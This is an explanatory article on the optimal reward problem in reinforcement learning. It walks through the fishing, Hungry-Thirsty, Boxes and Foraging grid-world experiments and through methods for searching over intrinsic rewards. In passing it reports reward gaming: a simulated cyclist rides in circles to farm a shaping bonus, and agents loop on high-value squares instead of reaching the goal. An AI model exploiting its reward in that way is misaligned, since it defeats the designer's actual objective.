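# Optimal intrinsic rewards as compressed knowledge of the training environment

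## The designer's objective, the agent's reward and the optimal reward problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal, the reward. Most research in the field takes the reward as given and looks for better ways to learn from it, but somebody has to choose the reward. Designers can often get more of what they want by choosing a reward that differs from their objective, even though rewarding the objective itself is the obvious choice. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defined the optimal reward as the one under which a given learning agent does best by the designer's standard, averaged over a range of environments. Finding it means trying out many rewards in those environments, so the best one contains information about them in a few numbers.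 That information can help an agent that starts with no experience, but it can also go out of date.

### An agent that learns to fish

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, used a toy world consisting of a six-by-six grid with some walls. One corner holds an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. At each time step the agent takes one action: it moves a square north, south, east or west, picks up a worm, or eats. It can eat worms on the spot, or carry one worm at a time to the fish corner, where the eat action gets it a fish. If it eats on the way, it consumes the worm.

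The agent's environment is everything it acts on, and the state is the situation at a given moment. Here the state consists of the agent's square, whether it is carrying a worm, and how hungry it is. Hunger belongs to the environment because "agent" means only the part that learns and decides. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, which is 1.0 for a fish, 0.04 for a worm and 0 for everything else. In this world the same action in the same state always has the same result, but in many others the result depends partly on chance. A Markov decision process is a set-up in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of what happened earlier.

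The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. To find a good policy, many agents first learn a value function, which estimates the future reward that follows from a state or an action. Later reward usually counts for less in this estimate. With Sorg's discount factor of 0.99, a fish 100 steps away adds about 0.37 (0.99^100) to the estimate.

Sorg's agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After every step it revises the entry for what it has just done:

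$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount factor, and the "max" term is the highest entry in the new state. The learning rate α, here 0.1, sets how far one experience moves the entry. All entries start at zero. When the agent eats its first fish, the entry for eating there rises to 0.1. On a later trip, the move that brings it to the fish corner with a worm earns no reward, but the entry for that move rises to about 0.01 because it leads to a state whose highest entry is now 0.1. Value thus spreads backward along the route, a little on each trip. The agent takes the action with the highest entry nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random, so it keeps trying other actions.

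Q-learning in a Markov decision process converges on the best policy if it has unlimited time and a learning rate that shrinks suitably, but the fishing agent has limited time. One fish is worth 25 worms, and an agent that has learned to fish gets more per step than one that stays in the worm corner and eats. Staying there is easy to learn, while fishing takes a long chain of correct moves, and a single misplaced bite along the way makes the trip fail.

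### Two jobs for one number

In this world, the reward values 0.04 and 1.0 define the score by which Sorg judges the agent, and the agent also learns from them. Standard practice uses a single reward function for both purposes, but Sorg's dissertation starts from the observation that the two functions can differ. A designer who wants a chess program to win could reward it only for wins, but that feedback comes once a game. A reward for taking the opponent's queen comes sooner and may help the program learn, although capturing queens is not the designer's goal.

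The designer's objective is the score for an agent's whole life. It was called fitness in the founding experiments and the extrinsic return in later ones. The intrinsic reward is the signal the agent learns from, when somebody has chosen that signal to help learning. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) distinguish extrinsic rewards, which define the task, from intrinsic rewards, which improve the way the agent learns. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) likewise separates a given reward that specifies the task from a second one that a teacher designs to speed up learning.

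There is a reasonable case against separating the agent's reward from the designer's objective. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, concede that giving the agent the designer's own goals is a powerful simplification, and that dropping it makes design harder. Sutton and Barto, in the field's main textbook, go further and advise using the reward to convey only what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Hand-made hints in the reward can go wrong. Sorg recounts the case of a simulated cyclist that rode in circles because it earned a small bonus for riding toward its goal and received no penalty for riding away.

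Singh, Lewis and colleagues published a second paper on the optimal reward, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, in 2010. It accepts the textbook's advice as a caution against writing the designer's hunches into the reward. It instead judges each candidate reward by what agents do over their lifetimes when given that reward.

The optimal reward problem assumes that the designer can score any life correctly but deliberately gives the agent a different reward to learn from. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the gap between what the designer wants and what the agent pursues has a different cause: the agent optimizes a proxy because the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly.

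### The problem stated in full

Singh, Lewis and Barto gave the definition in words, and the 2010 paper wrote it as a formula. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\; F(h)$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- h is a history, the complete record of observations and actions over one lifetime. A lifetime is the whole span over which one agent learns in one environment, starting from no experience.
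- F is the designer's objective. It turns a history into a single number, for example the amount of food eaten.
- A(r) is the agent A learning from the reward r. Its learning method and its senses are fixed. ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for the lives this agent might lead in environment E, which vary because both the agent and the environment involve chance.
- P is the distribution from which the environments come, and these are the design environments. The two 𝔼 symbols are averages, one over the luck within a life and the other over environments.
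- R_A is the set of allowed rewards, those that the agent's own machinery can compute.
- "arg max" picks out the allowed reward with the highest average.

F can be any function from histories to numbers, and it need not discount later events. In the founding experiments, the discount factor is a setting of the agent, and F counts food eaten late in life as much as food eaten early. Sorg writes the problem for one environment instead of a distribution, but the two versions are equivalent because a single environment can begin with a random draw that decides which world the agent is in. The formula also doesn't specify who or what does the maximizing. Singh and his co-authors had evolution in mind, with reproductive success as F and natural selection as the search, but an engineer can also run the search on a computer.

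The problem involves two nested searches. In the inner search, the agent spends its life looking for a policy that earns as much r as possible, and F affects its learning only so far as r reflects F. The outer search is over rewards. To score a candidate reward, Singh and colleagues draw an environment at random, start the agent with a fresh Q-table, let it live out its whole life under that reward, and compute F for the resulting history. They repeat this many times and take the average. One of their experiments scored 54,000 candidates this way. Whatever an agent has learned is lost at the end of its life, and only the reward carries over from one life to the next.

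The same nesting appears in current work on training AI systems. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), an overseer cares about the behavior of two agents, a solver and an auditor that checks on the solver, but not directly about their training rewards. An outer loop picks the rewards, and the agents adapt to them in an inner loop.

### Why the optimal reward cannot do worse, and when it does better

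The allowed set includes the fitness-based reward, which rewards only events that raise the designer's objective F, so that the rewards over a lifetime add up to F. If F counts offspring, this reward is 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. J(r) denotes the double average in the formula. Since r* has the highest J of any reward in the set, J(r*) is at least as large as J of the fitness-based reward.

The guarantee holds only if the allowed set of rewards includes the fitness-based reward, and only for the environments in P. It also concerns an average, so the optimal reward may do worse than the fitness-based reward in a particular environment or an unlucky lifetime.

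Whether the optimal reward does strictly better than the fitness-based reward depends on the agent. An agent that can already maximize the fitness-based reward gains nothing from a different one. Agents gain when their lives are too short to finish learning, or when they cannot plan far enough ahead or perceive everything they need. In one foraging test, where planning eight steps ahead was always enough to reach food, Sorg and colleagues found that a tuned reward helped agents that planned a few steps ahead but not those that planned eight or more.

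The fishing world shows the effect of short lifetimes. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and, for each length, searched over rewards that assign a number between −1 and 1 to each of three hunger levels: just fed on fish, just fed on a worm, and neither. Sorg made the comparison fairly generous to the fitness-based reward by adding whichever constant served it best. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the designer's ranking of outcomes, but it does change how a Q-learning agent explores early on.

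| Lifetime in steps | What the best reward found does | What the agent mostly eats |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Pays a little for worms, nothing for fish | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Pays highly for worms, penalizes fish heavily | Worms |
| 26,000 and more | Pays highly for fish, penalizes worms heavily | Fish |

In the middle row, the best reward makes fish repellent, although the designer values a fish 25 times as highly as a worm. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps, so an agent with 20,000 steps to live could learn it but would have too little time left to make up for what it lost while learning. In longer lives, the penalty on worms keeps the agent from eating them when it should be learning to fish. Agents with the fitness-based reward only began to gain from fishing in lives of about 40,000 steps. The best reward's advantage was slight in lives of up to 25,000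 steps, then grew sharply, and settled at roughly 450 points, or 450 fish, in lives of more than 40,000.

The result also depended on the agent. When Sorg made the agent act randomly more often, it lost more worms on the way to the fish, and the best reward switched to encouraging fishing only at a longer lifetime. The optimal reward therefore depends on the agent and its lifetime as well as on the world.

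In practice, an "optimal" reward is the best one found in a search. These searches try a limited grid of values, which the experimenters picked partly from experience with the same environments, so a better reward may lie between the grid points. Singh and colleagues say so in a footnote to the 2010 paper and mark the rewards they report with a different symbol from r*. What matters to them is that some rewards beat others. A search that includes the fitness-based reward can still fall back on it, so the guarantee of doing at least as well as that reward mostly holds, apart from errors that come from averaging over a finite number of simulated lives.

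### Intrinsic and extrinsic as a matter of degree

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from psychology, where they have slightly different meanings. An animal is extrinsically motivated when it acts to get a specific reward, and intrinsically motivated when it acts for the sake of the activity itself. The classic example is Harry Harlow's 1950 report that rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for hours without any reward.

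The evidence went against an influential earlier theory, Clark Hull's, which would have explained such curiosity as a learned reward, acquired because exploring has led to food or safety before. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn any such connection. Exploration also keeps its appeal without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward fades unless the pairing is renewed. In reinforcement learning, the value function corresponds to learned rewards and the reward function to built-in ones. Singh and colleagues accordingly treat intrinsic rewards as built-in.

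But once curiosity and hunger are both built in, it is hard to say what separates them. All of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, so their location doesn't distinguish them. The 2010 paper concludes that the difference is one of degree. A reward looks extrinsic when its link to reproductive success is direct and intrinsic when the link is less direct, with no sharp boundary between the two. Sex, for example, is more closely linked to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it.

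The continuum lies within the signal the agent learns from, so it does not conflict with the sharp distinction Zheng and colleagues draw between that signal and the designer's score. A tuned reward function for a foraging agent may reward both eating and opening the box that holds the food, and both rewards are intrinsic in the engineers' sense.

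## How a search over rewards records what stays constant across environments

A reward for opening a box records the fact that boxes in the agent's world hold food. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, such facts became part of the reward because rewards that fitted them scored higher, not because anyone wrote them in.

### How facts get into the reward

The search tests each candidate reward on many inexperienced agents in randomly drawn environments and keeps the reward whose agents have the highest average score. If a candidate happens to reward a step that leads to food, agents learn that step sooner and eat more, which raises the candidate's average even if no one knows why the step helps.

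Averaging over environments determines which facts the reward records. For example, if the north-east corner holds water in every environment, agents with a reward for standing in that corner find water quickly and the average is high. If water is equally likely to be in any of the four corners, the same reward helps in a quarter of the environments and draws agents to the wrong place in the others. What counts as constant therefore depends on the design environments. If the designers had always put the water in the same corner, a search over rewards that depend on position could have recorded which corner.

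Singh and colleagues hypothesized that the optimal reward would capture regularities across environments and the ways those environments interact with the agent's make-up, while the value function, which each agent learns during its life, would capture regularities of that agent's environment that other environments may not share. The reward would reflect the agent's make-up because the same kind of agent lives in every environment, so traits such as a short life or poor senses stay constant across them.

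### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

The 2009 paper tested these ideas in Hungry-Thirsty, a six-by-six grid world divided by walls with gaps into four three-by-three rooms. One corner has an endless supply of food and another an endless supply of water. These two corners are chosen at random at the start of each life and stay fixed until it ends, so there are twelve possible arrangements. The agent can move in four directions, eat and drink, but its moves sometimes fail, leaving it in place.

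The agent can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. Eating removes its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one point to the designer's objective. Drinking at the water earns no points but ends thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step, or after about ten steps on average. An agent that stays at the food soon gets thirsty and can't eat, so it has to keep going back for water.

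The walls make it harder for the agent to reach food before thirst returns. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) gives the distance between two corners of this grid as 5, 7, 10 or 15 steps, depending on the pair. Even if none of its moves fail, an agent that has just drunk and walks straight to the food has about a 59% chance of arriving before thirst returns if the food is 5 steps away (0.9^5), and about a 21% chance if it is 15 steps away.

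The agent uses Q-learning, as in the fishing world. Its state consists of its column, its row, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The candidate rewards ignore position and assign a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such rewards in lives of 75,000 steps. They tested each reward with several learning rates and rates of random action and counted the best result, so that a reward wouldn't score poorly merely because the agent's settings didn't suit it.

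The reward with the highest average had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row probably matters little, though it looks odd because it gives more reward for a meal that leaves the agent thirsty. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it ends up thirsty and not hungry only if thirst returns just as it eats, which happens at about one meal in ten. Singh and colleagues left the bottom row out of their analysis of thirst because the agent is almost always hungry.

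In the top row, a hungry agent loses 0.05 per step when thirsty and 0.01 otherwise. The reward found by the search therefore includes a thirst penalty of 0.04 per step, even though the designer's score does not directly include thirst or water.

### Why a penalty for thirst helps, and why it has to be small

A fitness-based reward in this world has only two possible values, one for hungry and one for not hungry, so drinking doesn't change the reward the agent gets at the time. The table entry for drinking rises only after the agent has repeatedly drunk, reached the food before thirst returned, and eaten. It must do this often enough for value to spread back along the whole route. With a thirst penalty, the agent's reward improves almost as soon as it drinks. The entry for drinking soon rises above neighbouring entries, and value begins to spread outward from the water even if the agent has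 not found the food.

Many of the candidates beat even the best fitness-based reward throughout the agent's life. The simplest fitness-based reward, which is positive when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect the reason is exploration. The entries in the agent's table start close to zero. If the agent gets a small negative reward on every step it is hungry, each action it tries soon looks worse than those it hasn't tried, so it tries new ones. A reward that is never negative doesn't encourage exploration in this way.

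Grouping the candidates by the size of their thirst penalty and taking the best score in each group shows how much the penalty mattered. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive penalty. The best scores peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around that value did better than no penalty.

Other reward values could keep the agent free of thirst for far more of its life, but they scored badly because agents stayed near the water and didn't eat enough. A drink keeps thirst away for only about ten steps, and the agent may spend most of those walking to the food, so it may be thirsty on the way back. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, a thirsty agent that walks ten steps back to the water loses roughly an extra 0.4, which one meal at 0.5 makes up for. With a penalty ten times as large, it loses roughly an extra 4 on the same walk and needs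 eight meals to make up for it.

The number 0.04 therefore reflects that water is useful, and also how quickly thirst returns, how far apart the corners are, how much reward the agent gets for a meal and how the agent learns. The search combined these factors into one number without measuring any of them separately.

People find it hard to choose such numbers by hand. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes Hungry-Thirsty as a test-bed in which practitioners have struggled to design well-specified rewards. The paper also tested a tool that measures how well each reward agrees with a person's preferences over sampled behavior. In a study of 11 people, the tool raised the rate at which they picked rewards that worked by 41%.

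### What the value function adds

The winning reward consists of four numbers that are the same whichever corner holds the water. During its life, the agent fills in a table of 864 entries, one for each of six actions in each of 144 states, and these entries determine where it goes.

Singh and colleagues drew the policy that one agent had learned. The agent headed for the water when thirsty and for the food otherwise, so it walked up and down the passage between the two. Its policy was mostly random in the rooms it rarely entered. The table contained where the water was and how to reach it, but only for the part of the world where the agent had spent its life.

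The agent needs both kinds of knowledge. The reward makes ending thirst worthwhile, but only the value function can direct the agent to a particular corner, and it starts empty in every life. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, count this fresh start as a weakness of many evolutionary methods, because each generation loses what the last one learned. Other methods let new agents inherit what earlier ones learned. In Hungry-Thirsty that would often do harm, because an inherited value function would send the agent to where its predecessor's water was.

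The results fit both hypotheses, but the set-up guaranteed part of the outcome. The reward could not have recorded the corner because position wasn't among its inputs, and the experimenters reset the value function between lives, so it carried nothing from one life to the next. The search did establish that thirst deserves a penalty and how large the penalty should be. Choosing one of 3,240 candidates added at most about 12 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The experimenters supplied the rest by making the reward depend on hunger and thirst.

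Dabney and Barto tried a seemingly simpler method, using a good value function as the reward, in a three-room grid with a fixed goal. They computed the value function of the best policy and then rewarded new agents with the value of each state they visited. These agents did no better than agents with random negative rewards. They appear to have found a loop of high-value squares short of the goal and stayed in it. Agents did well when Dabney and Barto instead rewarded the change in value from one step to the next, in addition to giving the fitness-based reward.

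### Other ways to search

Trying every candidate is slow. Testing each of the 3,240 rewards for a single life takes 243 million steps, and the experimenters needed many lives for each. Each added input also multiplies the number of candidates, so one more entry with ten possible values would mean ten times as many rewards to test. Singh and colleagues weren't trying to be efficient, but others soon looked for faster methods and tested them on Hungry-Thirsty.

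*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming to search over small programs that compute the reward. The method scores each program by how well agents that learn from it do over their lifetimes, then alters and recombines programs to make the next generation. Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, it found a reward that beat the best one from the exhaustive search. Niekum attributes the improvement to the programs' ability to produce any value, whereas the exhaustive search had to choose from a coarse grid.

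Niekum then added the agent's position as an input, so the search could find rewards that depended on place, which the original experiment had ruled out. The result was slightly better again, although progress lagged until about the tenth generation because there were more programs to explore. The reward could not have recorded which corner had the water, because that still changed from life to life. The small gain may come from facts about places that did stay constant, such as the position of the walls and the rule that food and water are always in corners.

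In another test, Niekum gave the programs two or four extra inputs of random numbers, and progress slowed only a little. A reward that reacts to random numbers gains nothing on average, so selection works against it. These early results, from a two-page paper, support the idea that a search can pick out the relevant inputs as well as set their values. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, went on to name three settings in which searching for a reward should help: when the agent faces a range of environments, when the environment changes over time, and when lives are short.

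Exhaustive search and genetic programming use only the final score of each life. Dabney and Barto also used the record of how the life went. They calculated how the score would change if the reward for a particular step were slightly higher. The reward changes the entries in the agent's table, the entries change the probabilities of its actions, and the actions determine the score. The chain rule of calculus connects these effects:

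$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial R(s,a,s')} = \sum_{t>0} \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial Q_t(s,a)}\,\frac{\partial Q_t(s,a)}{\partial R(s,a,s')}$$

Here ρ is the score for the life, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a, and Q_t is the agent's table at time t. Each table depends on the one before it, so the calculation starts at the end of the life and works back to the beginning. The method then shifts the reward values in the direction that raises the score, and a new agent starts a new life. The agent's choices must vary smoothly with its table, so Dabney and Barto used an agent that picks actions with higher entries more often instead of always picking the one with the highest.

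On Hungry-Thirsty, the gradient method took more than 100 rounds but only minutes of computing time, while the other methods took hours. Starting from random values, it found a reward that did almost as well as both the winner of the exhaustive search and a hand-made reward of 1.0 for becoming not hungry and −0.1 for everything else. The hand-made reward contains nothing about thirst, so nearly matching it is weak evidence that the gradient method's reward encoded anything about water. Dabney and Barto's agent also used a different learning method from the one for which Singh and colleagues had tuned their reward.

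The gradient method can also stop at a reward that no small change improves, even when a very different reward would be better. It gets no information from a life in which the agent never eats, because there is no score to trace back. Such lives are common when the reward is random. After one of these lives, Dabney and Barto changed the reward by a small random step, mostly where the agent had spent its time.

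Their results in a second world, where agents find food in boxes, show that a reward can also fit some environments at the expense of others. With the reward found by the gradient method, agents learned very quickly in some layouts and failed to learn in others. That reward still had the highest total score of the rewards they compared, slightly ahead of the one from the exhaustive search. A reward can therefore encode a fact that does not hold in every design environment, provided the fact helps enough where it does hold.

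Later methods extended the use of gradients to neural networks. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) again used Hungry-Thirsty as one of its tests.

### Reading facts off a winning reward

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives reasons not to treat every number in a winning reward as a fact about the environments. Metoyer's agents were neural networks, and each candidate reward consisted of twelve numbers that set how much an agent earned for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box, and whether it could earn this repeatedly. Metoyer scored 240 candidates on two tasks, both of which require the agent to pick up a key and open a door. Metoyer drew half of the candidates at random and generated the other half with an evolutionary method that concentrates each new batch around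 earlier winners.

The reward selected from the evolutionary half is positive for the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door or box in each attempt, and zero for repeats. Metoyer interpreted this after the fact as fitting the chain of steps that the tasks share. But the reward selected from the random half slightly penalizes drops, and the planned tests found no clear difference between the two rewards on the training tasks. Neither reward alone is enough to tell whether rewarding drops matters.

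Luck also affects which reward wins, because each candidate's score came from only three training runs per task. When Metoyer retested the three best evolutionary candidates with ten new runs per task, all of them scored lower, and the top one fell from 0.707 to 0.587 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor lucky candidates. That can't be the whole explanation, because the three best random candidates all scored higher when retested and overtook the evolutionary ones.

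Metoyer suggests that random draws did so well because only four yes-or-no choices mattered: whether to give a reward for pickups, for doors and boxes, and for repeats of each. One random draw in 16 gets all four right. If so, the winning reward held about four bits of useful knowledge, though Metoyer did not test this. Because both tasks involve the same chain of key and door, the search could not separate what helps with that chain from what helps more widely. Metoyer recommends selecting rewards on tasks that differ in structure, such as some with several doors or with distracting objects.

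## Two experiments: actions that pay off later, and food that moves

In Hungry-Thirsty, a drink helps the agent within a few steps, because it can then eat again. Singh and colleagues also built a world called Boxes, where a useful action may not help the agent for thousands of steps. In 2010 they added Foraging, where the food moves after every meal, so the agent can't just learn where the food is and go back. The search found a reward for handling objects in Boxes and, in Foraging, a reward for doing whatever the agent hasn't done recently.

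### The Boxes world

Boxes uses the same walled six-by-six grid as Hungry-Thirsty. Two identical boxes stand in two of the four corners, which allows six layouts, and stay there for the agent's whole life. A closed box holds food in the form of live prey. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step, then opens fully and the prey escapes. The agent can eat only during the half-open step, so it has to open a closed box and eat immediately. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 on each step. Each meal adds one point to the designer's objective and ends the agent's hunger for one step.

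The agent uses Q-learning. Its state consists of its square, whether it is hungry, whether each box is closed, half-open or open, and whether there is food on its square. It senses both boxes from anywhere in the grid. The table for these states has up to 7,776 entries, though many are for situations that never occur.

The candidate rewards ignore position and depend only on hunger and the two boxes, which leaves seven situations. The search tried 54,000 ways of assigning each situation a number between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues averaged their reported results over 200 randomly drawn environments, which were repeated draws from the same six layouts.

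Singh and colleagues ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, an agent's life lasts 10,000 steps and closed boxes always hold food. In the step condition, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so no agent can score in the first half of its life. This is an extreme version of a young animal's development, in which the animal plays for a period before its actions affect its success.

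The winning rewards, and the best fitness-based rewards for comparison, were:

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
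| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A fitness-based reward can have only two values, one for having just eaten and one for being hungry. Both winning rewards are also higher in the half-open state than in the other hungry states, although a half-open box adds nothing to the designer's score unless the agent eats from it.

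### Practice before there is food

During the first half of a life in the step condition, the agent is always hungry. With the fitness-based reward, it gets −0.01 on every step, whatever it does. As in Hungry-Thirsty, the small penalty makes it try many actions, but nothing it experiences leads it to prefer a box to a bare wall.

With the winning reward, the agent gets −0.05 on most steps and −0.01 on the step when a box is half-open. Opening a box therefore improves its reward by only 0.04, but in the first half nothing else the agent does changes its reward. Value spreads backward from the half-open state, as it did from the fish in the fishing world, and the agent learns where its two boxes are and how to reach and open them. A box has to close before the agent can open it again, so the agent also practices returning to the boxes.

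The scores over time show that this practice helped. The 2009 paper reports that agents with the winning reward ate at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onward, so they had little left to learn when food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward ate slowly at first and then faster, because they were only then learning that opening a box leads to food.

Before step 10,000, no agent in the step condition could have learned from its own experience that boxes were worth opening. That information came from earlier lives that the search had scored. Singh and colleagues add that a bonus whose influence fades as the agent learns would help here only if it lasted through the whole period without food.

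They expected the reward for opening boxes to have a more striking effect in the step condition, and the agent's behavior matched this expectation. But the reward itself is larger in the constant condition. Opening a closed box there raises the agent's reward by 0.25 if the other box is open (from −0.05 to 0.2) and by 0.12 if the other box is closed, compared with 0.04 in the step condition.

Singh and colleagues don't explain this difference. The step condition may favor rewards that keep the agent exploring. After 10,000 steps of small penalties, the entries in its table are mostly negative. A half-open box with food in it is a new state whose entries are still close to zero, so every action there looks good by comparison and the agent soon tries eating. A large bonus for opening boxes would raise the older entries and weaken this effect. The difference could also be partly an artifact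 of the search's coarse grid of values.

### Why the agent runs between the boxes

Agents with the winning reward ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box, waited for it to close, then opened it and ate.

Whether it is better to stay at one box or alternate between boxes depends on how fast they close and how far apart they are. Suppose the boxes are 5 steps apart and no move fails. An agent that stays at one box waits about 10 steps for it to close, then takes one step to open it and one to eat, so each meal takes about 12 steps. An agent that alternates takes 5 steps to walk, one to open and one to eat. When it returns to a box, about 12 steps have passed since it last ate there, and the box has closed in about 72% of cases (1 − 0.9^12). If the agent waits in the remaining cases, each meal takes about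 10 steps on average. If the boxes are 15 steps apart, the walk alone takes longer than the 12 steps per meal at a single box, so staying is better.

Singh and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose the closing probability of 0.1 by experiment so that running between the boxes would be better on average. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, while the best route between the boxes takes fewer than ten, averaged over the six layouts.

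The reward found in the constant condition fits this balance in three ways. It gives 0.7 for a meal when the other box is open, but only 0.3 when the other box is closed. An agent that alternates between boxes often eats with the other box open, while one that stays at a single box nearly always eats with the other closed. The reward for opening a box is also higher when the other is open, and a hungry agent loses less per step when both boxes are open than when only one is. In the step condition, only the difference between the two kinds of meal remains, and it is smaller. Singh and colleagues did not remove these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which of them the running depends on. Even without these differences, the reward for opening boxes could encourage running, because an agent that visits both boxes can open them more often.

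As with the thirst penalty, a stronger incentive was not always better. Agents with some other candidate rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they didn't stop to eat. The winning reward had to make opening boxes attractive, but not so attractive that agents skipped eating.

Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, describe the division of labor: the reward captures the need to open boxes in order to eat, and the agent learns the route to its own boxes. The details in the table allow a fuller list. The reward in the constant condition contains:

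- that opening a box is a step toward food, in every layout;
- that boxes close slowly enough, compared with the usual walking time, for a second box to be worth visiting;
- roughly how much opening boxes should count compared with eating.

The agent still has to learn which corners hold the boxes, how to get through the gaps in the walls, and that it must eat in the one step when the box is half-open. The reward also doesn't depend on the distance between the boxes, so the agent gets the same reward for keeping both open whether they are 5 or 15 steps apart.

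The experimenters narrowed the problem a great deal before the search began. They let the reward depend on the state of the boxes because they wanted to see whether a reward for playing with them would appear. Choosing one of 54,000 candidates then added at most about 16 bits of information. But the search found that opening boxes is good and that two boxes are better than one, neither of which anyone had written into the reward.

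### The Foraging world

In Boxes, the food's location differs between lives but stays the same within each life, so the agent can learn it. In Foraging, the food also moves within a life.

The world is a three-by-three grid in which walls separate the rows into three corridors, each with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at one of the dead ends. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at random in one of the other two. The agent's moves never fail. It perceives only its position, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm on its square. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

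These perceptions don't include which dead ends the agent has visited since its last meal. The worm can't be in any of those, so an agent that remembered them could work out where to look next. This agent keeps no record of its visits and treats what it currently perceives as the complete state of the world.

The agent learns by building a model of the world from counts, whereas the agents in the earlier experiments used Q-learning. If it has taken action a in state s ten times and arrived in state s′ four times, it estimates the probability of s′ as 0.4. Before it has tried an action in a state, it assumes that the action changes nothing. After every step it updates the model, works out the best plan according to the model, and takes the first action of that plan. It chooses at random only between actions that look equally good.

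### Why the fitness-based agent gets stuck

With a fitness-based reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, this agent ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that acted at random ate 60.5.

At first, the fitness-based agent's model has no record of food, so all actions look equally good and the agent wanders until it happens to eat a worm. It then plans to return to the place where it ate, but finds nothing because the new worm is in another corridor. This failure lowers the estimated chance of finding food there, but not to zero, and the model has no evidence of food anywhere else, so the agent tries the same place again. Sorg describes this as repeatedly attempting to explore the same location. The worm moves only when the agent eats it, so the first corridor stays empty as long as the agent keeps returning there.

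Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food where the agent has found it before. Better planning does not help, because the agent already plans with no limit on how far ahead it looks. Its plans are optimal for its model, but the model is wrong about where the food is.

### A reward for what the agent has not done recently

The search in Foraging considered rewards with two parts:

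$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

The first feature, φ_F, is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second, inverse-recency, grows with c, the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s, given its history h. The feature is 0 when c is 1, 0.5 when c is 2, 0.9 when c is 10, and 0.99 when c is 100. The weights β_F and β_c determine how much each feature counts.

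Exploration bonuses often shrink permanently as the agent gains experience, and designers usually want less exploration once the agent knows its world. This bonus grows back after every use. In Foraging, the agent must keep exploring because every meal makes the food's location uncertain again.

The winning weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency. Only their ratio matters, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's plans. An action that the agent hasn't taken for a long time therefore gives more than six times as much reward as eating. Sorg explains that the recency weight has to both encourage exploration and outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby. When the agent returns to a corridor it has just searched, repeating its recent moves there gives little reward, so a plan that leads to another corridor looks better. The agent therefore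 searches systematically, much like working through the branches of a tree one after another. The weight on eating still has to be positive, because otherwise the agent would eat only when it hadn't tried eating on that square for a while.

Sorg and colleagues retested the same weights in runs of 200,000 steps. They added an agent that tracks where the worm could be and uses this information when it plans.

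| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms per 1,000 steps in long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0086 |
| Random behavior | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 | 74.5 |
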